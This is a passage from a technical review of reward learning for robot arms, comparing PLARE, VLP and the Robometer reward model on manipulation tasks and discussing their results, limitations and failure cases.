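PLARE's experiments on a real Sawyer arm used 100 recorded episodes per task and 1,000 comparisons. With ten trials per method, PLARE had the highest success rates at lifting a banana and opening a drawer, and the CLIP reward failed completely. However, the paper's list of task descriptions gives CLIP's sentence for the drawer as "the door of the safe is opened". If the experiment used that sentence, CLIP's failure on the drawer means little.

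### What PLARE gives up

PLARE is simpler to train, since errors can't pass from a reward model to a critic and on to the policy. It also trains faster, taking 0.4 hours on the drawer task versus 1.3 for RL-VLM-F, though both times are short compared with ten hours of labelling.

PLARE's main drawback is that it produces no reward for new experience, so learning from new episodes requires new comparisons. A reward model can score new episodes, which lets the agent keep learning by trial and error, and the same reward can train a different kind of policy. PLARE also does not learn from recordings outside the labelled pairs. This hardly mattered in simulation, where 10,000 comparisons drew on about eight segments per episode, but it would matter with only 100 labels.

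A less obvious problem is that a VLM's label may reflect the result a segment shows rather than the quality of its actions. Suppose one segment shows an arm resting beside an open drawer, and another shows an arm pulling a shut drawer halfway open. A VLM that judges by the result may prefer the first. A reward model can learn from that label to give open drawers a high reward, and the critic can then learn that pulling leads there. PLARE has no critic, so it makes resting more likely and pulling less likely. Its results show that the labels were still useful overall, but the problem could grow in longer tasks, where segments start from very different stages.

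### VLP: a labeller trained in advance

Offline RL-VLM-F and PLARE both need thousands of new VLM labels for every task. VLP (February 2025) instead trains a preference labeller once. Liu and colleagues recorded expert, half-finished and random attempts at 45 Meta-World tasks and compared them by simple rules. A better attempt ranks above a worse one at the same task, an attempt at the instructed task ranks above an attempt at another task, and two attempts at the wrong task tie.

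On five tasks outside the training set, 97.4% of VLP's labels matched the scripted teacher's. With 100 labels per task, IQL reached an average success rate of 71% using VLP's labels and 63% using the scripted ones. The advantage may be partly luck, since the two sets of labels differed on at most seven pairs per task.

VLP's accuracy was 97.0% whether the instruction gave the correct colour of the object or a wrong one. Liu and colleagues interpret this as good generalisation. It also suggests the labeller ignored the colour, which would be a serious fault if it had to distinguish a red button from a blue one.

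### Robometer: one reward model for many robots

*Robometer* applies the same idea on a far larger scale. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and simulated robots, and used them to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with 4 billion parameters, as a reward model. The model takes a written instruction and eight frames of a video, and estimates for each frame how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete.

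The training loss has three parts. For successful recordings, the progress target rises evenly from frame to frame until it reaches 1, and the success target is 1 only in the last frame. Most failed recordings have no progress labels, because nobody has marked how far the robot got at each moment. They contribute through the third part, a preference loss on pairs of videos. Liang and colleagues create the pairs in three ways:

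- They pair a success with a failure at the same task, or a better attempt with a worse one.
- They pair recordings of two different tasks and give the instruction for one of them. The other recording loses and gets a progress target of 0.
- They play part of a successful recording backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work, and pair it with the original.

The known outcomes determine the labels, so no teacher has to watch these videos. Both videos always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

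Liang and colleagues tested the components on 976 new recordings from three institutions. The table shows how well the scores rise over time in successful videos, how well they rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and the average gap between successes and failures:

| Training | Rise over time | Ranking of attempts | Gap between success and failure |
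|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and preferences, with failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first measure barely changes while the second doubles, which fits the warning by Liang, Lin and colleagues about tests on successful recordings.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also used Robometer's reward, without labels for the new task, to improve $\pi_0$, a general robot policy. Their training method keeps the policy's weights fixed and learns which random noise to feed into it. Success on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, but only to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70%, but did not improve with RoboReward. Robometer was also used to detect when an episode had succeeded, so a person only had to reset the objects.

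In an offline test on a type of robot missing from Robometer's training data, policies were trained with IQL on a mix of expert and poor recordings. Those using Robometer's reward had on average 2.4 times the success rate of those using the best alternative. The reward worked best with a discount of 0.9, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its value. A sparse reward at the end of a long task almost vanishes at that discount, but frequent progress rewards remain useful.

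### When a reward model trained in advance is enough

A later test of Robometer on other tasks gave much weaker results. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, also trained $\pi_0$ on a Franka arm with the same noise-steering method. Training with the unmodified Robometer gave an average success rate of 40% over three tasks with 20 trials each. The rate was 80% for lifting a lid off a pot and 35% for pouring. On cup stacking, using Robometer reduced success from 45% to 5%, even though a person also supplied a correct success label after each episode.

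Robometer's scores suggest why. In the stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, and the model estimated about 50% progress before any cup had moved. It scored one failed pouring attempt 0.77 because the cup moved in the right way, while the human score was 0.4.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues improved Robometer's reward by adapting it with five to ten recordings per task, in most cases nearly all failures, along with a fixed set of successes. Average success rose to between 60% and 73%, depending on where the failures came from. Guiding the robot arm by hand through deliberate mistakes worked best, but simulated failures and videos of people failing with their own hands came close. Some of the gain may come from the successful recordings, which were the same for every adapted model.

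Adapting the reward model to the agent's own attempts had no special advantage. With five recordings per task, videos of people improved the ranking of attempts more than recordings of $\pi_0$ did. Ten recordings of $\pi_0$ helped as much as five hand-guided ones, but a reward model adapted with twenty was worse than the unadapted model. Training also lasted longer with more data, so overfitting may be the cause.

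This suggests that a reward model needs examples of failure on the same task, but that the agent need not produce them. The conclusion may apply only to agents like this one, which start from a competent policy and stay close to it. An agent that starts with random movements passes through many kinds of behaviour on the way to success, and a handful of failures recorded in advance can't cover them all, so repeated feedback sessions are more useful for it. Neither study refitted Robometer during training, so it is unknown how much that would help.

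Correcting some errors also requires examples of a particular kind of failure. Luo and colleagues traced the wrong-drawer problem to how Robometer processes the instruction. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. Its success detector reported success in 89% of wrong-drawer attempts and only 73% of successful ones, so using it to end episodes automatically would repeat the mistake. Training on pairs of videos from different tasks may not correct this, because the model can often distinguish the videos by the scene or the type of movement. Luo and colleagues recommend adding recordings of the same action performed on the wrong object.

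Testing the adapted model on recordings is a useful first check, but it can't replace testing the policy. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.40, which could be due to chance) between how well a reward ranked recorded attempts and how often the trained policy succeeded. The ranking test did show that the unmodified reward was poor for stacking cups, but it couldn't reliably identify the best adapted reward.
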